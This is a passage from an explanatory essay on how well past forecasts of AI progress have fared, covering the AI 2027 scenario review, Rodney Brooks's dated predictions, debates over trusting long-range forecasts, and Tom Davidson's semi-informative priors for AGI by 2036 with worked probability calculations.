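Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although multiplying medians from two questions gives only an approximation. This forecast is later than the AI researchers' 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, even though the researchers' definition is harder to meet because it includes physical work. As with tasks and occupations, the difference may come from the people surveyed, the wording or both. It is too early to judge the panel by its answer to that question, because its median date is still many years away.

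### A scenario and a sceptic

Individual forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, members of their group, the AI Futures Project, compared its first year with what had actually happened. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable quantities were advancing at only about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the best AI system in the scenario scored 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, while the actual best score was about 75%.

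At that speed, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. This is a fairly small error for such a bold forecast, though the authors were assessing their own work and had only nine months of events to check. The scenario seemed too fast to them in February but plausible again nine months later, before anyone could check its central prediction. In the title of their November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), they describe the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, as likely in 2027 "after all".

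Brooks has a longer record as a sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. For many of them he gave a date before which he thought the event would not happen. Such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that date, so it is easier to get right than a forecast of the year in which the event will happen.

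Forecasts about robotaxis seem to have been wrong in both directions. Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024. He could argue that the service isn't fully driverless because remote staff sometimes help the cars, but from a passenger's point of view his date was about eight years too late. Sergey Brin's date was too early, as he had promised self-driving cars for ordinary people by 2017.

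Brooks did better on AI research. He predicted that people would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and the boom in generative AI arrived almost exactly on time. A strict scorer could object that language models are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories appeared, but they were wrong, so his correct prediction about opinion could mislead people about the technology.

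In 2018 he expected skilful robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030. His newer forecast is more pessimistic: robots' dexterity will still be "pathetic" in 2036. This is among the most useful of his AI forecasts to watch, because companies are spending heavily on humanoid robots that would prove it wrong if they became dexterous by then.

### Which errors were early and which were late

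Whether these forecasts were too early or too late depended on the kind of task. In the table, "too late" means that the technology arrived sooner than predicted.

| Subject | Forecast too late | Forecast too early |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and language | Putnam competition, Olympiad gold medal, open-ended questions | Bug-fixing scores in *AI 2027* |
| Games | None of those above | Chess in 1957, StarCraft, Angry Birds |
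| Robots | 5 km race | Laundry, LEGO |
| Self-driving cars | Brooks on robotaxis | Brin on cars for ordinary people |
| Human-level AI | Not yet known | Simon's and Good's early dates |

AI may pass benchmarks earlier than forecasters expect but take longer to affect everyday life. The Metaculus results and the mathematics competitions point this way. Systems passed these exams years before most forecasters expected, while the predictions about telephone banking and truck driving remain doubtful. This pattern is plausible because a mathematics exam has clear rules and answers that anyone can check, while a company that wants to replace its telephone staff has to deal with unusual customers, old computer systems and the cost of mistakes.

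But games are benchmarks too, with clear rules and automatic scores, and AI took longer to master several of them than researchers expected. The more important difference may be how much companies invested. After 2016 they found that language models could write, translate and program for paying customers, so they spent far more on language models than on StarCraft. If so, a forecaster in 2016 needed to predict what companies would fund as well as which problems were difficult, just as someone forecasting a backflip in 2007 needed to foresee DARPA's competition.

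In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer by nearly every measure. For example, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. Alexander still expects a delay between capability and use. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of that work less than ten years after it becomes able to. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

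Fast adoption can also fall short of a bold forecast. Robotaxi rides have grown tenfold in about two years, but they arrived later than Brin predicted in 2012. Judging whether adoption of AI in general has been early or late would require old forecasts of how many people would be using it by now, and there are few. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, they told them to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

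Their list of tasks also had a gap much like the one in the 2004 internet survey. It gave separate dates for essays, translation, programming and several kinds of question, but none of its 32 items was one program that could do all of these, of the kind hundreds of millions of people now use.

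## Whether past failures should change confidence in AI predictions

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2036. Forecasters have expected some achievements in AI decades too early and others decades too late, so a reader has good reason to distrust the number but no obvious reason to raise or lower it. Some people ignore such forecasts. Others doubt the date but still worry, or think even a poor forecast is good enough to act on. Others argue that the failures of other technologies have little to do with AI.

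### Setting the predictions aside

As Karnofsky describes them, sceptics who take up Tyler Cowen's question about past thinkers reject new long-range forecasts because earlier ones failed, even before finding a specific fault, much as a patent examiner who has seen a hundred perpetual-motion machines fail can reject the next one.

Technology forecasts have a better record than perpetual-motion machines, none of which has ever worked, for reasons physics explains. Reviewers of old forecasts have mostly found that between a seventh and three quarters of them came true. This is a good reason to be less confident in a forecast, especially one whose author sounds certain, but not to treat it as worthless.

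Cowen gave a different reason in a 2023 blog post about AI. He pointed out that nobody foresaw the full effects of the printing press. AI may be a change of similar size, so he considers any specific story about where it will lead, including those in which it destroys humanity, to be a distant possibility. This argument is mainly about social effects, which forecasters have usually predicted worse than capabilities. It applies less to whether a machine will be able to do a certain job by 2036.

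Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower argument in 2024, about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no accepted theory for calculating the risk. They conclude that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their argument applies less well to forecasts of exam results or driverless taxis, because people can check those and learn from the errors.

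A more selective approach is to judge a forecast by its method. The programmer who scored Kurzweil at 7% also checked other well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10% right. He blamed their habit of applying one big idea, often exponential growth, to every subject with little knowledge of the details. The people he found more accurate knew their subjects well and examined their own mistakes. However, he chose these people from memory, and the one he scored at about 50% mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead.

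In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) applies a similar test to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that start from the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and worked out when a supercomputer would match it. According to Yudkowsky, this led Moravec to expect human-level AI in 2010. Later someone else estimated that evolution had needed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the brain, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. In 2020 a report for Open Philanthropy estimated the computation needed to train an artificial network as large as a brain, which gave a median date of 2050.

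Yudkowsky thinks all three make the same mistake, because an AI will use computation very differently from a brain or evolution. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that past failures should make people sceptical of a new forecast but still willing to change their minds. He also argues that the failures matter more if the new forecast repeats the old mistake.

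It can be hard to tell whether an old forecast failed. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that Yudkowsky misread Moravec. Moravec wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer would have it by 2030. Christiano thinks Moravec expected major effects from AI somewhere between those dates, with a wide margin of error. If he is right, it is too early to call Moravec's forecast a failure and use it against the 2020 report.

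### Uncertainty is not safety

In a 2023 reply to Cowen, Scott Alexander used the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will probably be fine. Nobody could predict what an enormous alien spaceship approaching the Earth would do, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

Cowen's defenders could answer that we aren't completely ignorant about AI, because people have feared many new technologies and humanity has survived all of them. This is a better argument, but it relies on a base rate instead of on ignorance, so they would have to explain why AI belongs with those technologies. The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because we wouldn't be here to examine it if one of those technologies had wiped us out.

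In 2017, Yudkowsky made a related argument about timing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility, but three years later he oversaw the first one. If inventors can be this wrong about their own work, most AI researchers could expect AGI to be decades away even if it were close.

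These two examples can't show how often experts make this mistake, and forecasters of human-level AI have often erred in the other direction. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky acknowledges that some people say a big invention is fifty years away when it is two years away, and others say it is two years away when it is fifty. He advises having a plan that would work with two years' warning or less. That may be sensible even for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

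### When less trust makes early arrival more likely

Someone who trusts a forecast less should usually give a wider range of dates. Whether this raises or lowers their estimate of the chance that AI arrives by 2036 depends on the date they first thought most likely.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of when an AI capability will arrive follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2046 and a standard deviation of eight years. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 2038 and 2054. 2036 is 1.25 standard deviations before the median, so the chance of arrival by then is about 11%. If the forecaster becomes less confident and widens the standard deviation to 20 years, 2036 is only half a standard deviation before the median, and the chance rises to 31%.

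Doubt has the opposite effect for a forecaster who expects the capability by 2031. Widening the standard deviation from four years to ten lowers the chance of arrival by 2036 from 89% to 69%.

Some of the change comes from an awkward feature of the bell curve, which gives some probability to years that have already passed. With a median of 2046 and a standard deviation of 20 years, there is a 16% chance that the capability arrived before 2026. The last column of the table removes those years and scales up the rest:

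| Median | Standard deviation | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2036 if it had not arrived by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 8 years | 11% | 10% |
| 2046 | 20 years | 31% | 18% |
| 2031 | 4 years | 89% | 88% |
| 2031 | 10 years | 69% | 55% |

This correction makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction. It also moves the median of the wider 2046 forecast to about 2050. The more doubtful forecaster therefore has a later best guess but still gives a higher chance of arrival within ten years.

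These calculations treat errors in both directions as equally likely. If forecasts of a certain kind are usually too early, a reader should also move the median later. Events predicted far in advance on forecasting websites happened less often than people expected, which supports moving it later. But researchers and superforecasters expected AI to master competition mathematics much later than it did, which is a reason to move the median earlier for similar tasks.

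Some people think that doubt should always push the predicted date back. Yudkowsky gives this view to an invented character, Humbali, who argues that anyone predicting an early date has concentrated their probability in a few years. If they admit they could be wrong, Humbali says, they should spread the probability out, which makes the median later.

Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. Humans existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who claimed to know nothing else might guess that it will take another 50,000. That guess spreads the probability extremely widely, but it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

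There is also no one correct way to spread probability out. Suppose two people know only that AGI will take between one and 100 years. One considers every year equally likely, which gives about a 9% chance that it arrives within ten years. The other considers one to ten years just as likely as ten to 100, which gives a 50% chance. Both could claim to be assuming as little as possible.

Humbali favours a median about 30 years away. Yudkowsky thinks this date appeals to forecasters because it sounds reasonable to them, and cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always expect human-level AI in 30 years. The 2020 report fits the rule exactly, but the surveys of AI researchers fit it less well, because their median has fallen from 45 years to 18.

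In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI to surpass humans, which proved wrong. He now declines to name a year, though he admits he behaves as if his median estimate were well before 2050. Not naming a year keeps him from getting the date wrong again, but it also makes his view hard to score.

### Acting on a mediocre record

Karnofsky calls the forecasting record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "mediocre" but not hopeless, and expects forecasts of advanced AI to be more reliable. The three writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning. Recent forecasters have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised calibration. Karnofsky thinks this effort should improve on casual guesses, but says he would take the forecasts seriously even if they were no better.

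Suppose a reader can't tell whether a forecast about AI is as reliable as Asimov's difficult predictions, 48% of which came true, or Heinlein's, 6% of which did. If both seem equally likely, the reader should give the forecast a 27% chance. That is far below what a confident forecaster would claim, but still high enough to matter for an event that could transform the economy.

This argument is weakened by the fact that effort doesn't guarantee accuracy. RAND's 1964 study took considerable effort, but only about one in six of its forecasts succeeded. Karnofsky was also a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay, so he was partly judging his own organisation's work.

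Another weakness is that the hit rates come mostly from claims much smaller than the claim that this could be the most important century in history. Kurzweil's boldest forecasts were right much less often than his forecasts on average. A reader might therefore start well below 27%, though it is hard to say how far below.

Whether a change in confidence matters depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a certain kind of AI arrived by 2036, but would be useless otherwise. On average, it is worth the money if the chance of arrival is above 2%. Someone unsure whether the chance is 5% or 30% can still decide to pay. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and they would need a better estimate.

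This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. An unreliable probability can still guide a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice, and such decisions are similar to the policies they recommend. Their criticism is more serious for measures with major drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, where the right choice depends on which estimate is correct.

The argument also shouldn't justify everything. If the possible damage is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance can seem to justify almost any expense. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities, and Yudkowsky rejects the claim that people should take the risk seriously no matter how unlikely it is.

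### Are gadgets the right comparison?

The record of forecasts about smartwatches and other gadgets may be a poor guide to forecasts about AI. The smartwatch was hard to forecast mainly because it was unclear whether people would want one and what for. There is much less doubt that employers would want a program that could do any office job for less than a salary. Researchers have also been trying to build such a program since the 1950s, whereas hardly anyone in 2005 was trying to build a watch that counted steps and showed messages from a phone. And AGI, unlike a named product, could come from any of several companies or methods.

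Yudkowsky's general rule is that a base rate is useful only if the past cases are similar enough to the new one. But anyone with a failed forecast can claim that their subject is different, and such claims can be as hard to judge in advance as the rival comparisons for the smartwatch were in 2014.

Gadgets seem a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do a task, but a better guide to whether households will buy a robot that can do it. For predictions about what AI will be able to do, a better comparison might be other things that scientists spent decades trying to build.

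### Estimating the chance after seventy years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) uses this comparison and several others to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. By AGI, he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet built AGI. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036.

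This question is about past failures to build AGI, whereas Cowen asked about past failures to predict the future. The two are easy to confuse because every year without AGI also adds to the failed predictions.

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains with diagrams, each year is one attempt. Every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure is evidence that this chance is low.

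Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If we know only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days, the rule gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise the next day. Applied to AGI after 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years, from 2021 to 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

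Davidson therefore lets the user choose a lower chance for the first year, 1/*a*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(*a* + *n*). To find the chance of success within *k* more years, first multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n*) × (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *n* + 1) × … × (*a* + *n* + *k* − 2)/(*a* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n* + *k* − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

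*k*/(*a* + *n* + *k* − 1)

By 2026 there had been about 70 years of failure. With *a* = 300, the chance of success within ten more years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With *a* = 100, it is 10/179, or 5.6%. The table compares these figures with the chance that the same person would have given for the first ten years of research:

| First-year chance | Within the first 10 years | Within 10 more years, after 70 years of failure |
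|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The failures greatly reduce an optimist's estimate but hardly change that of a pessimist, who expected them. In this model, a first-year chance of 1/*a* implies a 50% chance of success within the first *a* − 1 years. Someone who now gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2036 must therefore have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. Davidson concludes that the failures are a good reason to doubt very confident predictions of early AGI, but can't by themselves justify a very low probability.

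They are also weak evidence about which value of *a* is right. Suppose that in 1956 someone considered *a* = 100 and *a* = 1,000 equally likely. By 2020, after 64 years of failure, they should have moved only to 39% for *a* = 100 and 61% for *a* = 1,000.

With *a* = 100, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 8.9% if he counts failed attempts only from 1956. But people have tried to automate work since ancient times, and if he counts every year since 5000 BC as a failed attempt, the chance falls to 0.2%. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so he also tries weighting each year by an estimate of technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then counts as about 139 modern years, and the chance is 5%.

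### The dispute over the first-year chance

Most of the disagreement is about *a*. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it:

| Reference class | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
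| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, and his estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for this. The data on conjectures are the best of the four classes, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and warns that all the arguments behind it are fairly weak.

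Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other comparisons. One was with "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, but also flying to the moon, which people have done. Others were with hard business problems and with how long technologies take to go from idea to reality, such as from Charles Babbage's designs to Turing's computers. Davidson does not know what first-year chances these comparisons would give. The ancient ambitions would presumably give a lower one, since people have achieved few of them.

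A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AI research had no clear "first trial", so that trial's chance of success is meaningless and the method is "useless". Davidson can partly avoid this problem, because a user can calculate *a* from how likely such a project is to succeed within its first century, instead of from thinking about 1956. A 25% chance corresponds to *a* = 300. The result then barely changes if a trial lasts a month instead of a year, but the user still has to guess the chance for the century.

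Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If the method predicts that too many such technologies will arrive, its probabilities are too high. Suppose scientists had spent 70 years trying to build each of ten such technologies. With *a* = 100, each would have a 5.6% chance of arriving in the next decade, so 0.56 of them would be expected to arrive. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, which is why he treats 1/100 as an upper limit.

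A third commenter, also on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thinks the estimate should be higher. If the number of people asking when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of everyone who ever asks will live during the last doubling. Someone asking now should therefore suspect that AGI is close. But people could have reasoned the same way during the boom of the 1960s, and they would have been wrong. The argument also assumes that the number of people asking grows exponentially right up to AGI, which nobody can know in advance.

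The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried defining an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both have grown quickly, so these definitions fit many more attempts into a decade. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% when he counted years to 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power.

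He combined the three definitions and gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. By his definition it did not, so 4.6% is now the more relevant figure.

Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, which many people consider the most important evidence. He intended his figures as a starting point for people to revise. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were still far less capable than people.

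The evidence from 2026 may instead raise the chance of AGI by 2036. Suppose someone thinks that AI's recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds by five. With *a* = 300, this raises the chance from 2.6% to 12%, and with *a* = 100, from 5.6% to 23%. With *a* = 1,000, the chance rises to only 4.5%. Two people who interpret recent progress the same way can therefore give probabilities for 2036 that differ by a factor of five, because they started with different views of how hard AGI would be.
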